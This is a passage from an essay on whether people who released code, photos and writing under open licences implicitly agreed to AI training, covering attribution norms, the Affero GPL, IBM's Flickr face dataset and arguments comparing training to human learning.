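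When notices were missing, creators usually sent an email or complained publicly, and only occasionally sued. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied files from a hobbyist project for controlling model trains and removed the authors' names and copyright notices. A US appeals court held that a copyright owner could enforce a requirement to keep them even though the software was free, because releasing work this way can bring benefits other than money. The court was interpreting the Artistic License, which requires somewhat more than the MIT License does, but the decision made written requests for credit legally enforceable. It did not extend to unwritten requests, such as the hope that a profitable user would fund the project.

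### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, both publish contributors' text under Creative Commons licences that require credit and share-alike, but they handled credit very differently. Each time Wikipedia's editors save a change, they agree that a link or web address is enough credit. Dozens of people may have written an article, and most readers never look at the history page that names them. Stack Overflow shows the author's name beneath each answer, next to a running score that readers' votes help raise. In 2009 the site's founders asked anyone who republished answers to name the authors and link to their profiles and the original question.

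Both sites' written terms required sharing back, but only from people who adapted the text and passed on the result. Someone who learned how to sort a list from Stack Overflow owed nothing in return. Programmers also pasted short pieces of code from answers into closed products, often without credit, and few people objected. Both communities were stricter about wholesale copying. Wikipedia editors kept a public list of websites that republished articles, noted which ones followed the licence, and wrote standard letters to those that didn't. Stack Overflow moderators deleted plagiarised answers.

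Neither community had settled in advance what its licence meant for AI. In January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, a participant on a Wikimedia mailing list (preserved by The Mail Archive) asked whether AI training produces a derivative work, meaning an adaptation under copyright law.

### Personal websites

Most bloggers and other people with their own sites either stated no terms or put a routine "all rights reserved" at the bottom of the page. The customs were still familiar. Writers welcomed people quoting a paragraph with a link, but objected to anyone republishing a whole essay under another name. Most wanted search engines to visit their sites. Anyone who broke these customs risked an angry post or an email to the company hosting the copy.

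The closest thing to a written rule was robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994 after early crawlers had overloaded web servers. A site owner who noticed a crawler ignoring the file could block that crawler. But robots.txt only covers fetching. A blogger who admitted a crawler in 2010 had no standard way to allow search indexing but forbid other uses of her writing. Her silence about other uses is therefore weak evidence of whether she accepted or forbade them.

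### Why people contributed

Surveys can show whether credit or sharing back mattered to the people doing the work. In October 2001 and April 2002, Lakhani and Wolf surveyed developers on SourceForge, then a popular host for open-source projects, for *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005). They excluded projects with only one developer, then contacted members of a random tenth of the projects in active development and everyone on the mature projects. About a third of those they reached responded, for a sample of 684 people from 287 projects. The respondents' average age was 30, and 97.5% were men.

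Each developer could choose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project. Lakhani and Wolf counted about 40% of the sample as paid, because they either received money directly or had a supervisor who knew that they worked on the project during office hours.

| Reason for contributing | All | Volunteers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
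| To improve programming skills | 41.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8% | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| Believes source code should be open | 33.1% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7% | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Feels obliged to contribute because they use such software | 28.6% | 29.6% | 26.9% |
| Likes working with the team | 20.3% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| To enhance professional status | 17.5% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
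| Dislikes proprietary software and wants to defeat it | 11.3% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| To enhance reputation in the community | 11.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

Enjoyment was a strong motive. More than 61% of respondents said the project was at least as creative as anything they had ever done, and feeling creative was the strongest positive predictor of how many hours they put in. Practical need was just as important, with well over half wanting the software for their own use at work or at home. Someone who writes a program because she needs it, and enjoys the work, has already had much of her reward by the time she publishes it.

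Reputation looks minor by comparison, but the survey may understate its importance. Developers who cared about their reputation in the community worked longer hours, though the effect was about a third as large as that of feeling creative. The list had no option for being credited. The closest options were reputation and professional status, which both depend on people knowing who wrote the code. Between 17.5% and 28.5% of respondents chose at least one of these, depending on how many chose both. Even that range could miss developers who took credit for granted but would still mind losing it.

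Reciprocity mattered to a sizeable minority. Lakhani and Wolf also sorted respondents into four groups by motive. The smallest group made up 19% of the sample, and 83% of its members felt obliged to give something back because they used free and open-source software themselves. But Lakhani and Wolf didn't ask what a company that used their code would owe in return, and people can feel they owe a community something without thinking that every other user does too. The survey therefore can't establish the kind of mutual expectation that Bicchieri's theory of norms requires. It also leaves out Wikipedia editors, bloggers, and people who sent in an occasional fix without joining a project.

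### Running changed programs as a web service

The GPL was written on the assumption that anyone who wanted others to use an improved program would give them a copy. But web services let people use a program without getting a copy. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* illustrates the problem with a programmer called D, who improves a program you released under the GPL. If D distributes his version, he has to share the source code, and you can use his improvements. If he only runs it on his own server for the public to use, he can keep the code to himself.

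Programmers called this the "ASP loophole", after application service providers, businesses that ran software for customers over a network. Bradley Kuhn, a former executive director of the Free Software Foundation, thought "loophole" was the wrong word. In the abstract for his 2013 Southern California Linux Expo talk, *The Affero GPLv3*, he wrote that the issue hadn't been pertinent when the foundation drafted the GPL's second version in 1991. He still considered it serious, because it made the GPL about as permissive as a BSD licence for web services. An analyst at RedMonk, a software research firm, thought Kuhn exaggerated, because most software wasn't running on the web.

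The first response came from Affero, a company whose online service let members of virtual communities reward helpful people with feedback and donations. Affero wanted its code to stay open and worked with the Free Software Foundation on a modified GPL, which they announced in March 2002. According to the foundation's *FSF Announces Support of the Affero GPL, First Copyleft License for Web* (2002), the new licence added one provision to the GPL, which barred anyone from removing a feature that let a program's users download its source code. The foundation said it might put the same provision into the next version of the GPL, and invited comments.

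In the thread *Should the ASP loophole be fixed?* (2003), contributors to Debian, a free operating system, argued over whether a person who visits a website is using the software behind it. One position was that no visitor is a user of that software in any sense. If so, a rule that protects users' freedom doesn't entitle visitors to anything. David Turner disagreed. Both sides could claim to be defending the GPL's principles, because those principles referred to users and nobody had needed to decide whether a website's visitors counted.

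The foundation then tried a compromise in its second draft of the new GPL, which let individual authors add a requirement to share source code with people who used a program over a network. Smith supported the aim but thought the wording was clumsy, since it forced later programmers to preserve particular ways of delivering the code, even if they rewrote the program to communicate in a way that couldn't easily send files. Commercial users opposed even an optional requirement, and so did some free-software developers, partly on ethical grounds. Others wanted the requirement to apply to every program under the GPL, which the foundation considered "too drastic". In March 2007 it concluded that these views were "irreconcilable" and moved the requirement into a separate licence.

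It published that licence, the Affero GPL version 3, in November 2007. Anyone who modifies a program under it and lets people use the modified version over a network must offer them the source code. The Open Source Initiative approved the licence in March 2008, though at least one person objected on the initiative's mailing list, in *Affero Licence/AGPL*, that it restricted a right to modify software that US law already gave people.

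The meaning of the GPL didn't change. Companies that ran modified GPL programs on their servers were complying with its terms, even if some authors felt strongly that they were dodging its purpose. An author who wanted improvements back from them had to adopt the new licence, and many didn't. By 2013, Kuhn reported, interest had grown slowly, and most of those using the licence were companies that released code under its strict terms and then sold proprietary licences to customers who wanted to avoid them. lu.is' *AGPL is usually about free riding, not fragmentation or adoption* (2012) gives a more sympathetic explanation, that most developers who chose the licence wanted to stop others from taking their work without contributing. Both could easily be true, since a company that sells exceptions has good reason to dislike free riders.

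This precedent counts against the view that an unwritten duty to share back already covered new uses. When the community most committed to sharing back met a use that frustrated its purpose, it argued for more than five years and then made the duty optional in such cases. But the precedent also shows that authors took the purpose seriously enough to change the terms when technology let people avoid them. It doesn't settle whether copyleft applies to AI models, which depends partly on what a model contains.

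### IBM and the Flickr photographs

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs with measurements of the faces in them, to help researchers make face recognition work equally well for different groups of people. IBM took the photographs from a larger collection that researchers at Yahoo and Flickr, the photo-sharing site, had published in 2014. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes that larger collection as 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos, all under Creative Commons licences. IBM's own paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), says IBM chose it partly for its licences, its size and the variety of its images. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, notes that IBM downloaded a picture only if it had a Creative Commons licence. Photographers who had allowed others to reuse their pictures were therefore more likely to have them included in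 the data than those who had reserved all their rights.

NBC News reported this in March 2019, and some of the photographers were upset. Georg Holzer, who had more than 700 pictures in the dataset, had chosen Creative Commons so that nonprofits and artists could use his work for free, according to the NBC story quoted in Cubicgarden's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* (2019). Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found a picture of a friend's family eating ice cream. She thought she would have felt differently if IBM had asked her first, according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. David Shamma, who had helped build the Flickr collection, thought people expected research use in general but not the specific uses they later learned about.

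Others thought the outrage was silly. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) insisted that the photographers had licensed their pictures and that nobody had scraped them. New's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) said the licences allowed people to use the images for any purpose. That is too broad, because the Flickr collection included licences that forbid commercial use. IBM said the project was for research, not commercial purposes, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

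IBM had a weaker answer on credit. Harvey found that it credited none of the photographs, though many of the licences required it to. Creative Commons had advised that anyone distributing licensed works in a dataset must credit them where copyright applies, and that a link to a page with the details might be enough. Yet Holzer and West complained about face recognition and about not being asked, which the licences never mentioned, rather than about missing credit.

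Creative Commons responded to NBC's story the next day with *Use and Fair Use*, which said that fair use can permit AI training whatever the licence, and that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or controlling surveillance. Creative Commons wanted public policy to deal with those problems, and thought that good solutions would consider "the community norms of CC licenses" as well as the law. It didn't say what the norms were. But this was six years before its essay on reciprocity, so its idea that the licences come with unwritten norms did not begin as a response to chatbots.

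Creative Commons did not create an equivalent of the Affero GPL to restrict AI, so the practical remedies came from companies. IBM let people ask by email for their pictures to be removed, but it offered no tool to find out which pictures it had. The chipmaker Nvidia had used 70,000 Flickr photographs in a system that generated realistic faces. It did give photographers a way to search for their images, and it suggested a tag, "no_cv", for pictures that they wanted to keep out of computer-vision research.

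People in Illinois sued IBM and four other companies under a state law that protects biometric data, such as measurements of a face. The cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that Microsoft and Amazon won largely because the relevant events had not happened mainly in Illinois. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google settled in 2025. These cases concerned the privacy of the people in the pictures and did not decide what a photographer agrees to by choosing a Creative Commons licence.

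The comparison with code is imperfect, because a subject's family might object to a photograph being used for surveillance, a concern that doesn't arise with a function for reading dates. But the photographers' surprise is relevant because it shows that a person can knowingly give a broad permission while picturing only a few kinds of user. Holzer was thinking of artists and charities. It seems unfair to say that he agreed to face recognition in any meaningful sense, or to expect IBM to have guessed which users he had in mind.

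### How far the norms agreed

Flickr provides an unusually large record of the terms people choose when they release their work. In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, Harvey (2022) counted about 464 million photographs and videos on the site under Creative Commons licences that require credit, compared with under 4 million that their owners had released under CC0. Of the 464 million, about 302 million, or nearly two thirds, also barred commercial use. At least 97% of Flickr's images had no Creative Commons licence. Harvey takes this as a sign that most users would rather not share on such terms, though many had probably never opened the licence menu.

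Most photographers who chose a licence on Flickr wanted to bar commercial use, but programmers' main institutions had rejected that condition on principle. The Open Source Initiative refuses to call a licence "open source" if it excludes businesses or any other field of activity, and Stallman too was happy for people to make money from free software. There was therefore no single custom on commercial use, covering both groups, for an AI company to follow.

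Credit was the most widely shared request. The GPL, the MIT licence and the licences of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow all require it, and bloggers expected it when somebody quoted them. Credit could mean anything from a prominent name to a notice in a rarely opened folder, and people often tolerated small lapses. Far fewer people asked that others share their adaptations in return. Those who chose share-alike terms insisted on it, but even they disagreed about whether it applied to a program running on a server.

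Many other contributors asked for nothing in return. They wrote software because they needed it or liked writing it, put a permissive licence on it, and were pleased if anyone found it useful. A company that uses their work without sharing anything back has not broken a promise they relied on, though it may still have removed their names.

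## Was freely released work always meant for any use?

Some programmers are glad that AI companies trained on their code. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis and blogs as antirez, wrote in January 2026 that he feels "great to be part of that". He sees language models as a continuation of his lifelong effort to give more people access to code and knowledge, and he expects them to help small teams compete with big companies, as open-source software did in the 1990s. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, praised this passage and noted that programmers had argued about the post all day on two popular forums.

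Sanfilippo can only speak for his own code. He released linenoise, a line-editing library like GNU Readline, under a permissive licence. Readline's developers chose the GPL because they wanted something back, and they might feel differently from him about a company training AI on their library. A defence of AI training that covers both projects has to show that anyone who releases work gives up all say over how others use it. People who believe this appeal to the definitions of free and open-source software, the nature of gifts, the limits that authors could have set but didn't, and the harm that new limits would do to human readers.

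### Any purpose

The Open Source Initiative maintains the definition that most programmers use to decide whether a licence counts as open source. Under its fifth and sixth clauses, a licence can't discriminate against any person or group, or stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. According to *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the organisation wanted the widest possible range of people to contribute and commercial users to join the community. In its FAQ, the organisation tells authors that they can't stop "evil people" from using their programs, because "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too".

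In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman defends the same rule as "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. He argues that limits would achieve little, because a government that tortures people will ignore a licence that forbids torture, and its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit. Developers would also disagree about what to ban. One might forbid meat processing and another might forbid spinach, so a user would have to check the terms of hundreds of components before starting a task, and would probably switch to proprietary software. Stallman also objects on moral grounds that developers shouldn't have this power over others. He argues that we wouldn't accept a pen that came with conditions about what we could write, even though people write horrible things with pens.

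Supporters of the rule have applied it to hard cases. *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (Stack Overflow, 2022) describes a researcher's interviews with developers of an open-source tool for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. Most deepfakes online are pornography of women who never consented to it. One developer conceded that he couldn't stop people from using the software for things he disagreed with. Compared with making such pornography, training a coding assistant looks like a fairly mild misuse.

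In *Histomat of F/OSS*, Hong (2026), a free-software developer, argues that free licences permit any purpose, including AI training, so programmers should try to reclaim language models for everyone rather than withdraw their code. Hong nevertheless accuses AI companies of crawling websites so aggressively that it amounts to an attack, and of ignoring creators' explicit requests.

In Werd I/O's *I don't want my software to kill people*, Ben Werdmuller rejects the rule that open source software may be used for any purpose. He argues that authors who give their work away should be able to stop others from using it to kill people or spread hatred. Many people would agree with him, but he is proposing to change what open source means. His proposal doesn't show that a programmer who chose the MIT licence under the existing rule excluded any use.

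A better reply is to accept the rule but point out that it only forbids limits on who may use a program and for what purpose. It still allows conditions on how they use it. The Open Source Initiative gives copyleft and a requirement to acknowledge authors as examples of acceptable conditions. The Open Definition, a similar standard for knowledge in general, requires that anyone be free to use and share the work, "subject, at most, to measures that preserve provenance and openness". Preserving provenance, the record of where a work came from, means giving credit, and preserving openness means sharing back. Many creators accuse AI companies of withholding both. Permission to use a work for any purpose doesn't excuse anyone from meeting the conditions attached to it.

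The Free Software Foundation takes this position too. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the foundation announced in March 2026 that the AI company Anthropic's training data had apparently included a biography of Stallman. The foundation holds a copyright in the book, which it offers under a licence that allows use for any purpose without payment. It still said the right thing to do was to share the complete training inputs and the model with every user.

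A company can train a model on a program's source code without running the program, so freedom 0 doesn't obviously apply. Freedom 1, the freedom to study how a program works and change it, is more relevant. Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux, argued over this in February 2026, when the author of a free reminder program called Remind added a notice to its documentation. The notice forbade anyone to train a model on Remind's source code unless they released all the model's output under the GPL.

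Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write the third version of the GPL, commented as rfontana (2026) in *Is it free software?* that he was inclined to think the notice made Remind non-free. Other readers said that any ban on training would violate freedom 1, because training is one way for people to extract information from code. Remind's author, posting as dskoll (2026) in *Is it free software?*, didn't want that outcome but still wanted to keep the program out of models whose output wasn't under the GPL. The author rewrote the notice the same day to say that it was unsettled whether a model is a derivative work of the code used to train it, but that if it is, and no exception such as fair use applies, people may distribute the model only under the GPL. That seemed acceptable to rfontana.

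These are opinions from a comment thread, though Fontana is an expert. If they are right, programmers can't ban training and still call their work free software, but they can insist that the conditions they already set apply to models too.

### A gift without strings

*Open source beyond the market* (Signal v. Noise, 2019), the text of a conference talk by David Heinemeier Hansson, makes an unusually full case for treating code as a gift. Hansson created the web framework Ruby on Rails, which people had downloaded about 170 million times by then. Shopify had used Rails to build a company worth about twenty billion dollars, and contributed code in return. Twitter had become equally valuable but contributed nothing of substance, and it blamed Rails for problems that Hansson attributed to Twitter's own poor design. He chose not to resent this, reasoning that he had written Rails because he enjoyed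 it and that free riders don't use anything up, since copying software costs almost nothing. He described the MIT licence as "a charity without strings attached".

Hansson wasn't talking about AI, but his argument extends easily to it. If Twitter owes him nothing for Rails, an AI company presumably owes him nothing for training on it. Stephen Downes, who calls the social contract imaginary, has a similar attitude to his writing. He distributes his posts through feeds and social media because he benefits when people read them elsewhere, and he thinks sharing the ideas is what matters.

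They are right that people who give something away can't later demand payment for it. But Hansson's description leaves out the MIT licence's one condition, that copies keep the licence notice, which some AI developers remove when they clean their data. Hansson also says that the MIT licence is as different from the GPL as from proprietary software. He thinks that Stallman, like Bill Gates, treated distributing software as a trade, in Stallman's case in exchange for other people's improvements. On that account, Readline was never a gift, so Hansson's argument doesn't cover it.

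Hansson doesn't claim to speak for everyone either. In the talk, he said that Rails showed a possible truth rather than a universal one. In *Capture less than you create*, Hansson (2024) allowed that he might feel different if he were "a starving open source artist". A successful software entrepreneur can easily be relaxed about ingratitude, but a maintainer who needs her users to notice her may have released her code under the same licence with different hopes.

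People who give their work away can also judge how others use it. Sanfilippo is "scared" that a few companies will come to control AI. He thinks it is democratic enough so far, because models that anyone can download, especially Chinese ones, still compete with closed ones. So his pleasure at being in the training data depends partly on competition that may not last. In March 2026 he defended people who use AI to rewrite existing programs, but added that good citizens of the software world should try to improve on what they replicate. No licence requires that, so even one of the happiest contributors to AI training holds other people to an unwritten standard.

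### Limits that authors could have set

Hansson wanted to publish commercial code without letting competitors sell it as an online service, so he used the O'Saasy licence, which is essentially the MIT licence with that one right reserved for the copyright holder. Other authors could also have set limits by choosing the GPL, forbidding commercial use or reserving all their rights, and Downes suggests that anyone who doesn't want AI crawlers on their site should block them. An AI company might reasonably ask why it should respect a limit that an author never set.

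Rich Skrenta, executive director of Common Crawl, the nonprofit that archives the web, put this more bluntly. He told a reporter for The Atlantic that people who don't want their work online "shouldn't have put" it there. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes the exchange. The reporter had asked him about Common Crawl archiving news articles after their publishers had told it to stop. If it had, Skrenta was telling publishers who had set a limit that they should never have published online at all. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) said that the Atlantic article made several false and misleading claims about Common Crawl.

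The blogger Nick Heer was more sympathetic to Common Crawl on one point, writing in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* that publishers could have built stricter paywalls. They had left the full text where crawlers could fetch it partly because this helped search engines index it. That was reasonable when search engines were the main visitors, but Heer writes that such trade-offs suddenly became "fully opened backdoors".

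Skrenta also confuses making work readable with licensing it. Copyright is automatic, so a blogger who posts an essay without mentioning reuse keeps her rights. Many programmers are in the same position. When GitHub announced its coding assistant Copilot in 2021, the Open Source Initiative's *What does Copilot Mean for Open Source?* observed that many GitHub users never specify a licence. These users had let GitHub use their code to run and improve its service, but the organisation didn't think this meant they wanted to see it "laundered and reprocessed" by a tool in an editor. It thought Copilot was unlikely to break US copyright law, but didn't think this made the tool acceptable.

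The claim that authors could have set limits also depends on those limits working. Often they wouldn't have, because a licence can't override an exception to copyright, as Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023) explains. The short answer in its *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) is that "AI training is often permitted by copyright".

Whether the law permits training varies greatly by country and case. According to Creative Commons' *Copyright &amp; Generative AI Training* (2026), using pirated datasets or getting around paywalls can count against a developer. The European Union lets people copy lawfully accessed works for automated analysis, including AI training, unless the rights holder has clearly opted out in machine-readable form. Scientific research has a separate exception. American courts have ruled both ways. Hollich's *AI, Copyright,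 and the Commons*, a November 2026 presentation for Creative Commons, lists *Bartz v. Anthropic* as a decision that training was fair use and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as a decision that it was not.

Where a copyright exception covers training, it covers work under strict terms as well as work under generous ones. Suppose one photographer reserves all rights and another allows any use with credit. If training on both sets of pictures is fair use, neither could have prevented it by choosing different terms. The second photographer's licence is then very weak evidence that she agreed to training, because a stricter one would have made no difference. The argument that creators agreed is stronger in Europe, where an author who knows about the opt-out and doesn't use it has passed up a real chance to refuse.

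Open-source programmers also could not exclude a use they disliked, because open source does not allow limits on purpose. It is therefore somewhat unfair to fault them afterwards for not excluding AI training. They could have given up on open source, as Hansson did with O'Saasy, but that would have turned away many users they welcomed in order to prevent a use that most of these programmers had never imagined before about 2021.

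### Uses nobody foresaw

In a 2022 newsletter, *Why we need to dive deeper into AI*, Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, said he understood the anger against Copilot. He said programmers had been publishing code for more than 35 years to advance computer science and humanity, and now a company was using it for something they "never envisioned nor intended". Copilot was closed, so they couldn't study or modify it in return. He thought arguing about licences missed the point, which was fairness.

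Maffulli thought that people who put pictures, posts and code online had always known they were losing some control, and that community norms and open licences grew up to balance that control against the benefits of publicity and sharing. He thought these norms and licences rested on an assumption that "software is software and data is data". AI undermines the assumption because a forum answer can now also be an input to a system that writes software or helps to decide who gets a loan. "That balance is broken now," he wrote. He didn't think that moving code away from GitHub would fix it.

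A use isn't wrong just because the author didn't foresee it. The advantage of a standing licence is that users don't have to ask what the author had in mind. A programmer who released a small library under the MIT licence in 1995 probably didn't foresee smartphones, but hardly anyone would say that phone makers should have asked again before including it in their products. If a permission covered only the uses an author had pictured, "any purpose" would be almost worthless to anyone with a new idea. People who use CC0 explicitly waive their rights "in any current or future medium".

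A phone maker that includes the library can meet the condition by reproducing its notice in the phone's settings. The programmer didn't foresee the phone, but the arrangement still works as she expected. If a company instead trains a model on the library, the model can write similar code without the notice. Sentry's *Fair Source Software in the AI Age* points out that coding assistants don't normally supply attribution notices with their suggestions. The programmer had agreed to unknown uses on the assumption that people would use her code by copying it and that her notice would go with the copies.

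So Maffulli's point is weak evidence that the permission excluded training, but it does raise a real doubt about whether someone who trains on the code has met the conditions in the way the author intended. Frequently asked questions published by his organisation, the Open Source Initiative, also support him. They describe open-source licences as community agreements that embody a community's ethical assumptions, "even if they are not explicitly enumerated". If that is right, a company that reads only the written terms may miss part of what the community agreed to. However, the organisation doesn't list those assumptions, and its formal definition is mostly about users' freedom, with very little about their duties.

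The objection that creators couldn't foresee AI training also gets weaker with time. Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, wrote in August 2026 that "probably every single line of code" by every free and open-source developer is now in every large language model. In the same message, quoted in *For Approval* (Smith, 2026), Chestek adds that many of those developers are unhappy about this and believe it is unlawful. Anyone who starts an MIT-licensed project today knows that models will probably be trained on it. They may publish reluctantly, because the only sure alternative is to keep the code private, but they can't say training surprised them. The objection applies mainly to people who released work before they could have known, and they wrote much of what the first commercial models learned from.

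### The cost of narrowing "free"

Molly White, who edits Wikipedia and writes the newsletter Citation Needed, makes the best practical case against retreating from openness. In *Wait, not like that*, she describes people who discover unwelcome uses of work they released freely. A Wikipedia editor finds someone selling her article on Amazon as an e-book, and a photographer finds a wildlife picture in a collection of crypto tokens. White understands why they want to take back control, but she thinks the usual methods hurt the wrong people.

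Nobody can write a licence that blocks every use an author might come to dislike and still keeps the benefits of free access. Authors who reserve all rights make each person negotiate with them, which only people with time and money can do. Paywalls shut out readers who can't pay, and tests that check whether visitors are human shut out some disabled people. AI companies also train on work with all rights reserved, so a stricter licence may not stop them. White asks whether it really matters if a child learns how carbon dioxide traps heat from Wikipedia or from a chatbot trained on it.

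The way Creative Commons licences work makes this problem worse. According to the group's guide to using its licences for AI, the conditions on credit, sharing back and adaptation take effect only when someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly. The ban on commercial use is broader, covering every use that needs copyright permission. A doctor might put a health leaflet under a licence that forbids adaptations, hoping to keep it out of AI models. A volunteer who wanted to publish a Vietnamese translation would then have to get her permission or give up, while an American AI company that trained on the leaflet under fair use would not have to comply with the licence. Hollich still gives the same advice in 2026, that stricter licences mainly burden human users and do little to prevent AI use.

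Stricter terms have some effect. Some developers, including OPEN-1B's, exclude code that isn't permissively licensed, so a programmer who switches from the MIT licence to the GPL would keep later versions of her code out of models like theirs. But she would be withholding it from developers who already try to respect programmers' wishes, while companies that ignore licences would carry on as before.

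All this is good advice about what to do next, but it would be just as good if AI companies had broken a promise, so it doesn't show that people who released work expected nothing in return. White herself calls the companies' relationship with the commons "vampiric", because they depend on projects such as Wikipedia while loading them with traffic and hiding them from readers who might have become editors or donors. Her answer to free reuse is "yes, like that, but under fair terms", meaning credit, payment for the extra load on servers, and respect for the communities that do the work.

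Creative Commons also holds both views. It tells authors not to use licences as a barrier to AI, but calls the present situation unsustainable. In May 2025 it announced that it was developing a way for people to signal their preferences, and said that "a social contract", rather than copyright, would govern these signals. White and Creative Commons are among the best-known defenders of continued openness, and neither thinks that a company may take whatever it likes and owe nothing.

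White has also tried attaching an unenforceable request to a free licence. She published her website about failures in the cryptocurrency business under terms that let anyone reuse it with credit, and separately said that she didn't want crypto projects to use it. The notes to Creative Commons' legal texts encourage people to respect such requests "where reasonable", although the licences don't require it. She doubts that AI companies would take any notice. But a request at least lets them know what she wants, and nobody could fairly blame them for failing to guess it if she had said nothing.

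### From CC0 to the unlicensed essay

The view that creators released their work for any use is almost entirely right for work under CC0. These creators can't easily object that they didn't foresee AI training, because they chose a legal text designed to cover uses they couldn't foresee. They can still make requests, and scientists who use their data should still cite it. But a company that trains on a CC0 encyclopaedia entry and gives nothing back is doing what the entry's author invited everyone to do.

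For Tailwind CSS and other work under licences that require only credit, the argument that free release permits any use answers objections about purpose and money, but not about credit. The MIT licence lets a rich company use the code for free in a product its author hates, and training is hard to distinguish from the other uses that "any purpose" allows. But the author did ask for her notice to be kept, and no defender of the rule against limits on purpose denies that she could. The company may have a good legal defence, since a model trained on Tailwind may contain no copy or substantial portion of it. That defence depends on how training works, and doesn't show that she never wanted her notice kept.

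Readline's developers also have to accept that companies may train on their code, since the GPL they chose doesn't let them exclude a field of use. But they clearly wanted something in return. Even Hansson, who dislikes the GPL's approach, describes it as a trade. People still dispute whether their terms apply to a model. The history of the Affero GPL should make the developers cautious, because it showed that a company can defeat a licence's purpose without breaking its terms.

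The argument is weakest for the blog essay with no licence, although Mustafa Suleyman and Skrenta both made their remarks about work on the open web, where most pages have no licence. No definition of open source covers the essay, and its author never gave the public permission to adapt it. A company that trains on it has to rely on an exception to copyright or on custom, and the web's customs hardly covered training. But the author set no conditions, so she can't point to a broken one, as Readline's developers might. We can't infer much about her from Downes's relaxed attitude to crawlers, because his site carries a Creative Commons licence.

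## Is training a model like a person learning from public work?

An essayist who posts without a licence hasn't given anyone permission to adapt her work, but people can still learn from it. Someone who reads forty essays about baking bread and then writes another owes their authors nothing except credit for anything she borrows closely. Many defenders of AI companies think training is much the same. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, calls this the "freedom to learn" and warns that restricting it would hurt start-ups more than large companies.

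If training a model is like a person learning from public work, companies have only done what the implicit social contract always allowed. People who released work expected others to learn from it, usually without thanking them.

Engineers borrowed the word "learning" from human psychology to describe adjusting a model's parameters, so their use of it doesn't settle whether training is like a person learning. The analogy also treats the model as the student, but the complaint is about the company, which copied creators' work onto its servers and used it to build a product. The useful comparison is therefore between what a person may do with public work and what a company may do with it by machine. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in relation to artists, and some of their arguments apply poorly to people who gave their work away.

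### Stolen labour

In August 2022, a picture made largely with the image generator Midjourney won a competition at the Colorado State Fair. Artists organised protests against such systems, mainly accusing them of theft. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Goetze (2024) concludes that companies steal artists' labour. Other kinds of theft fit less well. Downloading copies isn't a heist, because artists keep their originals. Plagiarism is a little closer, since image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but that is uncommon. They can also imitate a living artist's style, but so can human beginners.

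The argument starts from John Locke's idea that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. When an artist turns shared materials such as stories and techniques into a picture, she mixes her labour with them and so owns the result. A developer who uses her picture without permission is like a baker who steals a farmer's grain to make a cake. The baker's work gives him no right to the cake, because the grain wasn't his.

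Human artists also learn from pictures that other people own, so if AI companies steal pictures by training on them, nearly all art would seem to be theft too. Goetze replies that the two cases differ in what artists understood when they shared their work. Artists knew that other artists would learn from it, and generally approved. They had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion to build image generators, so Goetze argues that those companies needed explicit consent. Goetze compares the artists to people who share personal details with friends on Facebook, which the company then uses to target advertisements.

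Goetze also makes an argument about fairness. Locke held that people could take things from the common stock if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a picture doesn't use it up, so the rule doesn't apply directly. But human artists study a limited number of works and produce new ones slowly, while an image generator draws on its whole training set and works very fast. Goetze thinks this deprives artists of income and benefits already rich companies. That fails John Rawls's test, which allows inequalities only if they help the worst off.

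The appeal to what artists understood is the best part of the paper. It explains why a student may freely study a picture that a company may not train on, without giving artists a veto over everyone they influence. It also fits the case of the Flickr photographers who had imagined artists and charities using their pictures, then found them in face-recognition research. But it assumes that people may not take information unless some norm allows it. Goetze supports this with an example from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong. Those notes are private, though, while an essay on the open web is public. When search engines began copying websites, no established norm allowed that either, yet most site owners came to welcome it because it brought them readers. They seem to have judged the new use by how it affected them, rather than by whether a norm already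 covered it.

The argument from labour also changes once an author has released her work, because owners can give things away. A farmer who puts up a sign saying "take what you like" can't accuse the baker of theft, and releasing work under CC0 is like putting up that sign. The MIT licence is more like a sign saying "take what you like, but name the farm". A baker who takes the grain without naming the farm has behaved badly, but it would be odd to say he stole it. Goetze extends the charge of theft to ChatGPT and Copilot, on the grounds that they were built on work taken without consent. That charge fits the unlicensed essay fairly well, but not Tailwind CSS, whose developers gave permission and can complain only that a company ignored their condition.

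Programmers have a better case for credit than artists do. Goetze finds it odd to object that image generators don't list their sources, because artists don't usually have to list theirs. But it is normal for programmers and Wikipedia editors to ask for credit.

### Harm without theft

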